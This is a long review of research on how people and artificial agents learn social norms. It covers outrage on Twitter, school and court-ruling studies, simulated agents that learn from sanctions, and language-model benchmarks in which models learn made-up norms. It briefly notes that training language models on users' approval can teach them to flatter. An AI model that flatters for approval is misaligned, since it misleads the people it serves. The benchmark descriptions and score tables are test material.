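News events could explain part of the link between one day's likes and the next day's outrage. When a scandal breaks on Monday, angry tweets can get many likes that day, and the users who wrote them can have more to be angry about on Tuesday. In *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, Rasmussen and Petersen (2023) found that offline events drove all the major shifts in political hostility on Twitter during the 2020 US election year. The most hostile and like-minded networks magnified these events, but the events also drew in users not previously inclined to hostility.

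To test cause and effect, Brady, Crockett and their colleagues built a simulated Twitter. Participants first scrolled through 12 posts on subjects such as Donald Trump and immigration. For some participants, 75% of the posts expressed outrage, and those posts had more likes and shares. The others saw no outrage. Participants then repeatedly chose whether to share an outraged or a neutral tweet on the same subject, and immediately saw how many likes and shares their choice got, which was usually more for outraged tweets.

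Participants tended to choose tweets that matched the posts they had seen, whether outraged or neutral. Both groups chose more outrage as they received feedback, although the British Psychological Society reports that feedback had a weaker effect on those who had seen neutral posts. This seems partly at odds with the Twitter data, in which people in moderate networks responded more to feedback. The results may differ because a moderate network still contains some outrage, whereas participants in the neutral condition had seen none and had reason to think it unwelcome.

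The experiment shows that people can learn from feedback what a network rewards. But the researchers had told participants to get as many likes and shares as they could, so it doesn't show how much people care about likes when they post for themselves. Nor does it show that anyone felt angrier or judged the underlying behaviour more harshly. (Developers who train language models on users' approval give the models a similar incentive.)

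### Overestimating how angry others are

A user also learns a network's norms by reading its posts, and readers tend to overestimate how angry the writers are. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) used the classifier to find tweets about American politics as people posted them. Within 15 minutes, the researchers messaged the writers and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how outraged and how happy they had felt while tweeting. Republicans and Democrats then rated the writers' feelings from the tweets, which were shown without names or pictures.

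The first study had 133 authors and 110 readers, and the second had 200 authors and 190 readers. In the third, 350 new readers judged the tweets from the second study. In each study, readers rated the authors' outrage about 0.6 points higher than the authors themselves did. Readers did not overestimate happiness, so they weren't exaggerating every emotion.

The gap was almost the same in both studies, although the median time authors took to reply was 106 minutes in the first and only 25 in the second. This makes it less likely that the gap arose because authors had calmed down before they answered. Authors may also write more angrily than they feel because outrage earns likes, and Brady and colleagues could not fully separate such exaggeration from misjudgement by readers. However, the gap was larger for readers who used social media more to follow politics, and an author's history of likes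 did not predict it. This suggests that readers' expectations are at least part of the cause, though the correlation with social media use was only about 0.2. The authors were also an unusual group, since no more than 16% of the people the researchers messaged replied.

Brady and colleagues then tested how such errors affect a reader's impression of a whole network. They made two feeds of ten tweets each. The people who wrote the tweets in both feeds had reported very little outrage, between 1.2 and 1.4 on average, but earlier readers had overestimated the outrage in one feed much more than in the other. New participants each saw one feed, written by supporters of their own party, and described the network behind it. The first row of the table comes from an experiment with 523 people and the other rows from one with 1,013.

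| Participants' estimate | Feed with less overestimated outrage | Feed with more overestimated outrage |
|---|---|---|
| How outraged the network is (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| How warmly it feels about its own party (0 to 100) | 56 | 75 |
| How warmly it feels about the other party (0 to 100) | 48 | 16 |
| How politically extreme its typical member is (0 to 3) | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The researchers created much of the difference in the first row by giving one feed tweets that had sounded angry to earlier readers. More surprisingly, participants rated the angrier-sounding network at 5.8, although earlier readers who judged its tweets individually had rated them at only 5.3 on average. Participants seem to have given the angriest posts extra weight.

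Participants in the second experiment also inferred different injunctive norms depending on which feed they saw. They rated how appropriate it would be to post each of ten new tweets to the network, on a scale from −3 to 3. The advantage of outraged tweets over neutral ones was about 0.7 points greater among those who had seen the angrier-sounding feed. These participants had learned that the network welcomes outrage, even though the people who wrote the tweets in that feed said they had felt hardly any.

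Real feeds add a second bias, because a politically extreme minority writes most of the political posts that people see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten members of a network of 100 are at 6 on the outrage scale and the other 90 are at 2, so the true average is 2.4. If the ten write 70% of the political posts, the average outrage level of a post's author is 4.8, and a reader who overestimates each author by 0.6 will put the network at 5.4. Most of that error comes from who posts, so a reader who learned to judge each post perfectly would still put the network at 4.8.

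Overestimating others' outrage can also lead people to express more of it. Brady and colleagues suggest that people may exaggerate their anger to fit in with a majority that doesn't exist, while moderates keep quiet because they think they are outnumbered. Later readers would then see even more outrage, although nobody had become angrier. Telling people how others really feel might help, but they could forget it if they see the same skewed feed every day.

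*Morality in the anthropocene* argues that people's responses to moral conflict evolved in small groups and are often poorly suited to the internet. Part of the reason may be that people online hear from a much smaller share of the community. Someone who hears ten people complain in a village of 30 has heard from a third of the village, but ten angry posts may come from a tiny fraction of a network.

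In *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, Carriere (2026) reanalysed the data behind the findings on overestimated outrage. He corrected an error that had duplicated observations in the first three studies and still reproduced all the reported effects. The same data can't show whether readers on other platforms, or readers of less political posts, also overestimate outrage.

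Some hostility also comes from users rather than the platform. In the cross-national survey *Social media users experience more political hostility*, people who were hostile online to gain status were also hostile face to face, so likes may encourage their hostility but aren't its only cause.

### Pupils who take a public stand

In schools, researchers can change what pupils see around them and then count how often they fight. *Changing Climates of Conflict* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2020) documents an experiment, first published in 2016, at 56 New Jersey middle schools with 24,191 pupils. The researchers randomly chose 28 of the schools for a programme in which a small group of pupils publicly opposed conflict for a year.

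The researchers asked every pupil to name up to ten schoolmates they had recently chosen to spend time with. They called the 10% of pupils named most often at each school *social referents*, because these pupils attracted the most attention. They then invited about 26 randomly chosen pupils per school to join the programme, so the number of social referents in each group also varied at random.

Elizabeth Levy Paluck told CNN (2016) that the team wanted the message to come from pupils because pupils learn a school's norms by observing what other pupils think and do. Princeton University's *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016) reports that some of the social referents were in the middle of conflicts. A Bayesian learner should take particular notice of them. Everyone expects a model pupil to oppose fighting, so a poster with that pupil's name on it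 reveals little about the school, but the same poster from a pupil who often fights is much harder to explain unless attitudes are changing.

The programme used both ways of learning. Pupils learned their schoolmates' views from signed posters and Instagram messages. Group members could also give an orange wristband to pupils they saw helping someone or stepping in to stop a conflict. Each member had 20 to give, so a full group of 26 would have had 520 for an average school of about 430 pupils. Praise was therefore plentiful, though only somewhat more than half of the invited pupils regularly attended the training sessions.

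The original article reported that the programme cut disciplinary reports of conflict by 30%. In a 2018 *Correction*, Paluck and colleagues lowered this to 25%. They had calculated the original figure by dividing a rounded, adjusted effect (0.06) by a rounded, unadjusted average for the control schools (0.20). The correction also states that the overall effect was not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly account for it. Only 49 of the 56 schools had supplied disciplinary records.

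The evidence about who delivers the message is more striking. Child and Family Blog's *Bullying at school can be reduced by half by influential students* reports a 60% reduction at schools where social referents made up at least a fifth of the group. This supports the idea that pupils learn norms from the people they watch most, but such a large estimate from a subset of only 28 schools may shrink in a replication.

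Fewer disciplinary reports could mean that pupils fought less, that they fought where staff couldn't see them, or that teachers at schools with a popular anti-conflict programme sent fewer pupils to the office. Pupils at these schools also said they talked more with friends about how to avoid conflict, according to the US National Science Foundation, which makes a real change in behaviour more likely. But pupils who still think fighting is fine may stop because it has become embarrassing. The researchers could have tested whether pupils' own moral views had changed by following them to a new school where nobody wore the wristbands.

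### A court ruling as evidence of what others think

The US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck used the ruling to test whether an institution can change people's beliefs about others' opinions without changing their own.

Before the ruling, they ran an experiment in which participants read different articles about the coming decision. The experiment had more than 1,600 participants, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Those who read that the Court would probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage thought other Americans were more supportive of it, and became more supportive themselves.

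The real ruling had a narrower effect. In a five-round survey of 1,063 people, participants perceived more public support after the ruling, but their own attitudes didn't change. Tankard and Paluck found the same pattern when they compared different people before and after the ruling. Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) reports that perceived support rose among participants of every political ideology.

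People may treat the Court's decision as a sign of public opinion because they see a trusted institution as representing society. The ruling is indirect evidence at best, since judges decide what the constitution requires, not what most people want. Participants could also have learned from what followed the ruling, such as news coverage or friends' celebrations. The survey could not separate these influences because there was no comparable country where a court had ruled the other way.

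Attitudes moved in the experiment but not after the real decision, and the reason is unclear. Participants probably answered soon after reading the article, and may have given an opinion they would have dropped a week later. Most Americans had also heard the arguments for years by the time of the ruling, so they had little left to learn about the issue itself.

Attitudes may change more slowly, or respond more to local decisions. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* describes research on the years from 2004, when Massachusetts became the first state to allow same-sex marriage. Anti-gay bias declined more sharply in states that passed their own legislation. A vote by state legislators is better evidence of local opinion than a federal ruling. But attitudes in those states may already have been changing faster, which would help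 explain why they legislated.

A change in the law can also provoke opposition. *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage* describes four responses that scholars have proposed: more support, a backlash, polarisation, or no real change because the law only follows opinion. The research it reviews generally points towards more support for sexual minorities' rights. However, *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, a Behavioral Scientist article by researchers describing their own work, says that Supreme Court decisions change perceived norms, sometimes dramatically, but not personal opinions.

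Sudden events can affect what people say in the same way. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* notes that many people saw Donald Trump's 2016 election as legitimising xenophobic remarks that had been unacceptable before. Someone who starts making such remarks the week after an election probably held the view already and now expects less disapproval.

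Changes in what people say can still affect moral learning, because others learn from what they hear. A man who opposes same-sex marriage may keep his opinion to himself once he thinks most people disagree with him. His children then hear fewer objections than he did at their age. Laboratory evidence suggests that people judge behaviour to be more moral when it seems common, so the children could grow up with a different moral view from their father's, even if he never changes his mind.

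## Simulated agents that learn from observed acts and sanctions

Tankard and Paluck could not separate the effect of the Supreme Court's ruling from that of the news coverage that followed, but the designer of a simulation can remove one source of evidence and keep the others. The designer knows which norms the agents follow and can easily check whether a newcomer has learned them. Simulations can also include robbery and violence without hurting anyone.

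A simulation can show that a way of learning works under the designer's assumptions, but not that people learn this way. The designer decides what the agents perceive and want, and a striking result may come from one of those choices.

### Generosity in a cooking game

Some artificial agents learn only from people's acts. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents on recordings of 300 US adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Their paper, *Culturally-attuned AI*, is the published version of the cooking-game study that appeared as a preprint in 2023.

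Each participant controlled a chef who had a minute to deliver as many onion soups as possible. A second chef, secretly controlled by the computer, had to walk further for its onions and called for help whenever it passed the bridge between the two kitchens empty-handed. Participants could leave an onion on the bridge, but this lowered their score because it took time they could have spent on their own soup. Their pay didn't depend on their score.

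In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. Everyone swapped sides for the second round. A randomly chosen half worked next to a computer chef that gave them onions, and the other half worked next to one that never did. In the third round, everyone returned to the easier side. Participants who had received help shared about twice as much as before, while the others' sharing hardly changed. The gap between Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant.

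These results make it doubtful that the agents learned a culture's values. In the preprint, Oliveira and colleagues reported that gender, age, ethnic group and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing, a figure missing from the published article. A person's group is therefore a weak predictor of how much they will share. Men also shared more than women, and 48% of the Latino participants were men, compared with 22% of the White participants. The researchers still found a difference between the groups after adjusting for gender, but they trained the agents on the unadjusted recordings.

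To train the agents, the researchers cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short episodes. Each began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when the onion went into the participant's own pot or onto the bridge. Only 476 episodes (16%) ended on the bridge. An agent then searched for a reward function under which the best way to play would resemble how one group had played. The researchers had the agent use this function as its own, so it adopted the group's apparent values as well as estimating them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' learner, by contrast, adopts other people's values only to the extent that it cares about those people.

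The agent trained on Latino participants valued the other chef having an onion at 0.27, on a scale where having onions in its own pot was worth 1. The agent trained on White participants valued it at 0.08. These values differ by a larger ratio than the groups' sharing did, but they are scaled values for one feature among several, so they don't show that Latino participants cared three times as much.

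Oliveira and colleagues also tested the reward functions in six rearranged kitchens. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. In every kitchen, the function learned from Latino participants assigned a higher value to sharing, relative to cooking, than the one learned from White participants, which is evidence that the learned values didn't depend on one floor plan. But the researchers only compared the rewards that each function assigned to the two courses of action. They didn't compare how many onions people gave away in the new kitchens.

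In a further test, the agents had to decide at each step whether to donate one unit of money to a poorer agent. The researchers translated "the other agent has an onion" into "the other agent has the resource", so the agents did not discover the similarity between onions and money. A simplified calculation shows how the learned values affect the decision. An agent that runs out of money loses the 1 point for having money and receives a penalty of 1, so it is 2 points worse off for that step. Suppose one donated unit keeps the poorer agent from running out for one more step. The agent trained on Latino participants should give if this raises its own risk of running out by less than 13.5 percentage points (0.27 ÷ 2), while the agent trained on White participants should give only if the added risk is below 4 percentage points. In the simulation, the agent trained on Latino participants did donate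 more often. Nobody has checked whether Latino and White people would differ in this way in the same game.

The agents never received any reactions. Their input was 18 numbers giving the positions of the chef and the onions. It didn't include the other chef's calls for help, so a participant who shared only when called looked the same as one who shared unprompted. Participants may also have shared because they feared resentment from a player they took for human. The method can't distinguish this motive from kindness, and the trained agent shares whether or not anyone could resent it for not sharing.

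### Inferring rules from restraint

Norms often forbid things, so an observer has to learn them from what people don't do. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that do this without seeing any punishment. The agents lived beside a polluted river and ate apples, which grew back more slowly if agents picked too many or nobody cleaned the river. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including one against taking apples from another agent's territory and one requiring cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watched them and considered 68 possible norms.

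The newcomer assumed that the others wanted apples but followed shared norms, so it treated an agent walking past an apple it could have eaten as evidence of a rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes an apple on a neighbour's land 80% of the time if no rule forbids it and 10% of the time if one does. Leaving the apple is then 4.5 times as likely with the rule as without it (90% against 20%), and three such cases together are about 91 times as likely. After seeing all three, a newcomer that first gave the rule a 5% chance would give it about 83%. If the agents didn't like apples, leaving them would not be evidence of a rule.

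The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 simulation steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that model-free learners need, but their newcomer had a considerable head start. It could observe everything, had a roughly accurate model of how its world worked, and had a list of candidate norms that included the right ones.

It also learned many norms that didn't exist. By the end, it was at least 95% confident in 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it was that confident in were real. That is roughly four real norms and nine false ones. Some of the false norms were near-duplicates of real ones, such as a duty to clean the river at a different level of pollution. Others came from situations that never arose. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody moved about when it was more than 55% polluted, and newcomers concluded that doing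 so was forbidden.

The newcomer made the opposite mistake with a norm that obliged farmers to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, and after 300 steps the newcomer was only 40% confident that farmers had to pay.

Reactions could correct both mistakes. An unpaid cleaner's anger would show that farmers are obliged to pay even when they don't. If a newcomer moved about beside a filthy river and nobody objected, it would have evidence that this was allowed, especially if the others usually objected to violations. But the simulated newcomer was so averse to breaking norms that it was unlikely to test any it believed in. A child who is too careful to test rules could similarly keep believing in some that adults don't enforce.

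In another experiment, agents died and newcomers with no knowledge of the norms took their place. A norm against picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the population forgot obligations such as cleaning the river even when agents lived for 600. This was partly because a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch, whereas every agent demonstrated the apple rule. The design also contributed, because agents that were unsure of the norms reconsidered which ones to follow every ten steps and often abandoned a duty halfway through.

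Three agents that started without any shared norms tried out possible norms, watched each other do so, and came to agree on some. Many of these served no purpose. The agents were worse off if they broke a norm they believed in, even a useless one, so agreement alone was enough to keep it going.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left out punishment partly because designers can give machines the goal of complying with norms. They point out that sanctions otherwise provide both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to follow it.

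### How a pointless taboo can help

Agents need practice to learn to punish, and enforcing a useful norm may not give them enough. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, tested this with agents that foraged for berries, some poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so an agent that fell ill had trouble working out which of its earlier acts had caused the illness. It learned to avoid poisonous berries more easily when other agents punished it for eating them, because the punishment could come before the illness.

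The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents with both taboos learned to obey them and to punish violations faster and more reliably than agents with only the useful taboo, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. An expanded group published this line of work in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

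A likely explanation is that the extra taboo creates more violations, which give agents more practice at punishing. Suppose an agent sees two others eat poisonous berries in each round. If it also sees three eat the forbidden harmless berry, it has five chances to practise instead of two. Agents then punish violations of either taboo more consistently, which makes it easier for violators to learn to comply.

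The pointless taboo also harms agents, who give up edible berries and are sometimes punished for eating them. Once agents enforce the useful taboo well, they have little left to learn from the pointless one. The experiment therefore doesn't justify keeping a pointless rule indefinitely, and it offers even less support for rules that seriously restrict people's lives.

Children may get similar practice from games. When a three-year-old corrects a puppet for pushing a snail shell the wrong way, a mistake does little harm. To test whether this practice makes children better at objecting to hitting, an experimenter could randomly assign some children to play games with many arbitrary rules.

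### Learning from everyone's sanctions

Unlike Köster and colleagues' agents, those in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) decided as a group what was taboo. They were given no list of forbidden acts, and their own pattern of punishment defined which acts were forbidden. In one game, agents planted and ate berries of three colours. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it occupied, so the agents did best if they all planted the same one. But half of them got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, half got twice as much from green, and all of them preferred eating to planting. An agent's colour showed what it had last planted, or turned grey when it had been eating, so the others could recognise a free-rider without having watched it.

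Agents could zap one another with a beam. One zap froze the target for 25 steps, and a second zap soon afterwards also took away 10 of the target's points. All agents received a shared record of who had been close enough to zap whom, what they had seen, and whether they had zapped. Each agent used this record to learn to predict whether the group would punish what it was looking at. It then got a small reward for zapping when it predicted that the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it predicted otherwise.

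Groups of these agents agreed on a colour more often than ordinary reinforcement learners did. They also earned more, even after subtracting what they lost by being zapped. They zapped each other about as much as the ordinary learners did in the berry game, and more in a second game, in which the agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. The gain must therefore have come from a change in whom they punished and when.

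The designers built in the agents' tendency to punish as the group does, but people show a similar tendency. In Son and colleagues' experiments, participants punished more when others did. In the simulation, the agents' conformity magnified whatever pattern of punishment happened to appear early. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. In an all-blue field, every agent gets the ordinary reward for each berry. If the whole field were red, half the agents would get twice as much and the other half would lose nothing. But the others are likely to zap the first agent that plants red in a blue field.

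Vinitsky and colleagues also removed the shared record, so that each agent learned only from the sanctions it saw directly. In the pollution game, these agents had far fewer examples to learn from, and they did better than ordinary reinforcement learners but worse than agents with the full record. The researchers compare the shared record to gossip, through which a whole community can learn about one person's transgression. Human gossip is less accurate, though, and people may pass on only the violations that annoyed them most.

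When the agents never stopped updating their predictions, their earnings rose quickly at first and then fell, so the designers froze the predictions after 50 million steps. They suggest two possible reasons for the fall. Early on, agents sometimes zapped cooperative neighbours by accident, and others may have learned to copy this. Or, once everyone had stopped doing something, there were no more examples of agents being punished for it, and the network may have forgotten that it was forbidden. The behaviour could then return. If forgetting is the cause, an arbitrary rule that agents occasionally break might help by continuing to provide examples of punishment, but only if what agents remember about one rule carries over to another.

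Later researchers used sanctions and norm learning for other purposes. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (2022), agents sanction one another, which encourages them to take on different jobs. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) extends norm learning to agents that must coordinate with people, whose norms no designer chose.

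### Anger in a queue

Unlike a zap, which physically stops its target, an onlooker's sanction is often just an angry look. In *Noe*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021) simulated agents that could punish each other by showing emotion. Each simulation had 400 agents, who gradually lost health and died unless they got food from a shop. The shop served eight of them at a time, and the rest had to queue or push in. The designers supplied the norm of queuing, so the agents only had to learn whether to follow it.

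Noe agents responded with negative emotion when someone pushed into the queue and with positive emotion when someone waited. They responded to anger from others with something like shame or guilt. Anger around an agent also amplified the value it gave to the expected results of its next act, reflecting people's tendency to overestimate bad outcomes when in a bad mood. Tzeng and colleagues compared this society with three others. Agents in the obedient society always queued, those in the lawless society pushed in when they couldn't get food, and those in the sanctioning society rewarded and penalised each other directly, without emotions.

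| Society | How often agents followed the norm | Deaths, out of 400 agents | Average wait, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Always | 55 | 9.0 |
| Lawless | 22% | 82 | 5.5 |
| Sanctioning | 88% | 169 | 2.6 |
| Noe | 99% | 54 | 9.0 |

More agents died in the sanctioning society than in the lawless one. In the sanctioning society, some agents learned the norm of queueing before others did, and some of these early learners died because slower learners pushed in ahead of them. These deaths partly explain the short waits, since fewer than 60% of the agents were left to queue. Noe agents learned to queue after about 100 steps, compared with about 1,500 in the sanctioning society, so there was much less time for slower learners to exploit those who queued.

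The same thing could happen in a playground if half the children have learned not to hit back and the other half still hit. The restrained children would get hurt more until the others learned too. How quickly a group learns a norm can therefore matter as much as whether it eventually learns it.

Noe agents had emotions, but they also considered the likely consequences of following or breaking the norm, including death, while agents in the sanctioning society relied on past rewards and penalties. The results therefore don't show that emotion made the difference. Separating the two influences would require one society that considered consequences but had no emotions, and another that had emotions but ignored consequences.

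Noe agents also read each other's emotions perfectly and never faked them. By contrast, Brady and colleagues found that people reading tweets overestimated how outraged the writers felt. An agent in a queue that mistook another's boredom for anger could wrongly conclude that it had broken a norm.

### Reading a human face

A robot among people has to recognise their emotions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed the faces of people watching an agent perform a task badly, and trained a neural network to estimate from these faces how good or bad the events in the task were. The network could rank events by how rewarding they were using recorded reactions, and improve the agent's performance using live ones. The researchers also transferred it to a new task, where they used it to estimate how well a robot had handled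 objects.

People react anyway, so a robot can learn from their facial reactions without requiring them to make any extra effort or decide what score to give. However, a user who knows that the robot is learning from their face may start to exaggerate their expressions, as parents do with toddlers.

The robot also has to work out which act a person is reacting to. Suppose it does one thing per second and people take between one and three seconds to react. A wince could be a reaction to any of three acts, or to a message on the person's phone. The robot could assign a little blame to each of the three acts every time. If people wince whenever it drops a cup, dropping cups will soon have more blame than turning left, which only sometimes happens just before a wince. But if the robot always reaches across someone's face to pick up the cup it then drops, it can't tell which of the two acts bothered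 them, however many winces it sees. To find out, it would have to reach across someone's face without dropping anything, or drop a cup it picked up elsewhere.

Anticipation makes the timing even less reliable. A person who sees the cup sliding towards the edge may wince before it falls, then look relieved when it lands on a carpet. Under Balkenius and colleagues' equation, that relief counts as positive, so a robot that attributes it to the drop would wrongly learn that people like seeing cups fall.

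Viewers who wince at a clumsy robot are reacting to its poor performance, not necessarily to a moral wrong. A system that reduces every facial expression to a single estimate of good or bad cannot distinguish a victim's pain from an onlooker's anger or a spectator's boredom.

### A fairness rule inside the learner

Even a system that reads faces perfectly would learn to plant blue berries if everyone around it frowned at red ones. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) argue that agents learning from existing behaviour, including Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's, risk spreading whatever unethical norms they find. They therefore gave their own agents the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off member of the group as well off as possible.

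The agents apply the principle to themselves as a kind of conscience. An agent receives a reward of 0.4 when its act improves the worst-off agent's position, and a penalty of 0.4 when it could have done so but chose another act. The researchers liken the reward to happiness from helping and the penalty to guilt. Unlike the shame of a Noe agent, this penalty doesn't depend on anyone else's anger, so the agent receives it even if every other agent approves of its act.

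In one test, four agents had separate allotments that produced different amounts of berries, and they could throw berries to each other. The researchers measured an agent's well-being by how long it could survive on its current health and berries. The lowest well-being in the group was 10.8 for the Rawlsian agents and 7.2 for agents that lacked the principle. Inequality was 0.10 for the Rawlsian agents and 0.20 for the others, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality. More of the Rawlsian agents' shared norms involved giving, such as throwing a berry to a neighbour in poor condition when one is healthy and has berries to spare.

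The worst-off agent's improvement is unsurprising, because the agents were rewarded for it. The rise in the group's total well-being, from 51.5 to 59.8, is more informative, because a fairness rule could have made the group poorer. The researchers reduced the Rawlsian agents' rewards for finding and eating berries to compensate for the added reward, so the difference isn't just due to their getting more reward overall. But each agent could see exactly how well all the others were doing. This would be much harder in a playground, where the worst-off child may have learned to hide their distress.

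## Tests of language models as newcomers, and training on approval

The agents in those simulations started with no knowledge of human customs, whereas a language model has already learned about most of them from text. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) had language-model agents live together in a simulated town, where a smoker gradually accepted a norm against smoking indoors and later reminded another agent of it. But the underlying model's training data almost certainly included objections to indoor smoking, so the result doesn't show that the model could learn an unfamiliar norm.

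Researchers use made-up norms to test language models for *normative competence*, the ability to work out from interaction which norms a group enforces and to act on them. Models also encounter human reactions much earlier, when developers train them on which answers people like, and this can teach them to flatter.

### Fifty made-up norms

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed language models as newcomers in a simulated café with up to nine scripted agents. The model had an errand, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and at each step it could move one square or wait. The café also had a hidden norm, one of 50 the researchers wrote, such as leaving by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, or queuing in a zigzag. Any agent could break the norm, but a red cross visible to the others then marked it for one step. The model lost 20 points for each violation, as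 much as it could earn from the whole errand.

The model had 200 steps to learn the norm. One of the scripted agents ignored the norm, so the model could see others' violations as well as its own. After every step, the model wrote down its latest guess at the norm. It then used its final guess in three new visits to the café and three to a different place, such as a library. The researchers arranged these visits so that the shortest route always broke the norm.

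| Newcomer | Errand completed without a violation, same café | Errand completed without a violation, different place | Goals reached, same café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four smaller models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
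| Best human performance on each of 25 norms | 88% | 88% | 100% |

The errands were easy for the strongest models. Sol also succeeded about twice as often when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than following it. Each model had only one learning period per norm, so the gap between Opus 5 and Sol could be partly due to luck.

For humans, Li and colleagues report only the best performance on each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. If every participant had a 41% chance of passing and either passed or failed outright, the best of four would pass about 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴). The average participant could therefore have done worse than Opus 5. Li and colleagues included people only to check that the tasks were solvable.

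### Learning from one's own violations

The models' guesses improved most after the models broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

In one run in the café, where shirt colour showed each agent's group, Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 moves that this rule would forbid, without receiving a red cross for any of them. Sol kept its guess until step 96, when it received a cross for one of its own moves.

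Every violation in NormGym brings a cross, so a single unpunished move should have been enough to reject the guess. Even a learner that expected only one violation in ten to bring a cross should have rejected it long before step 96, because the chance of 173 unpunished violations in a row would be about 1 in 80 million. Forgetting is unlikely to explain why the model kept the guess, because its memory covered the last ten steps, which would have included about 30 of these moves on average. Sol may never have checked its guess against what the others were doing. That would have meant working out the distances between several agents at every step, whereas a cross on itself immediately showed that something was wrong.

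The prompts may have contributed to the difference. They drew special attention to a cross on the newcomer, and the memory recorded at each step whether the newcomer had received one. Researchers could test this by making other agents' crosses equally prominent.

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking norms and receiving crosses. Sol graded all the guesses, including its own. People who checked a sample of the grades agreed with about 70% of them.

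Models also inferred rules that the café didn't have. Opus 5 often listed four or more rules for a single norm, and 43% of all its rules had no basis in the real norm. In one run, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added a compulsory exit route and areas to keep clear. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated newcomer made the same kind of mistake. Opus 5 could still succeed most often, because obeying an extra rule in this café usually means a longer walk at most.

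Li and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it never completed an errand without breaking a norm. The most effective training taught it both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. This raised its success rate to 13.7%, or 7 visits out of 51. But it still rarely revised its guesses after watching others, so it had not learned to use the evidence that the models had neglected. Larger models might gain more from the same training.

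### Copying habits along with the norm

In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Gemma-3 4B, joined two other models as a newcomer to discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. The other two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm, and otherwise replied "No response." The 48 norms included using a star emoji, writing exactly three paragraphs, and replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watched at first, then took part more and more often.

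A newcomer that remembered only its last ten discussions rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a much stronger Claude Sonnet model. They therefore added a component that rewrote the newcomer's message before the others saw it, and compared four designs.

| Design | How it adapts the message |
|---|---|
| Direct edit | Rewrites it to match past conversations between the other agents |
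| Infer and edit | Describes the norm in a sentence or two, based on conversations that followed it, then rewrites the message to fit |
| Contrastive | Looks for differences between messages that followed the norm and newcomer messages that the others refused to answer |
| Theory of mind | Estimates what each agent takes the norm to be and how it enforces it, and updates these estimates after each discussion |

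Direct editing worked best, following the norm about 61% of the time without ever stating it. The other designs depended heavily on the model that did the rewriting. Infer and edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B but only 6% with Qwen3 8B. Models followed norms that required only a small insertion, such as a symbol, about 61% of the time, but followed norms that required an exact count only 17% of the time. Some of these failures may have nothing to do with learning the norm, since a model that has learned to use the word "true" exactly twice may still miscount.

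The researchers then gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The designs that followed the norm more often also copied more of these habits. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning emoji, but the newcomer's description of it also required a star and the words "side" and "velmish". The contrastive and theory-of-mind designs, which take refusals into account, copied the habits somewhat less.

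The researchers had asked for some of this copying. The direct-edit prompt tells the model to match the patterns in past conversations, which include habits. In infer and edit, the model sees only conversations that followed the norm, so it can't compare them with refused messages. But the models still had useful evidence, because if only one of two agents uses a star and both get answers, the star can't be compulsory.

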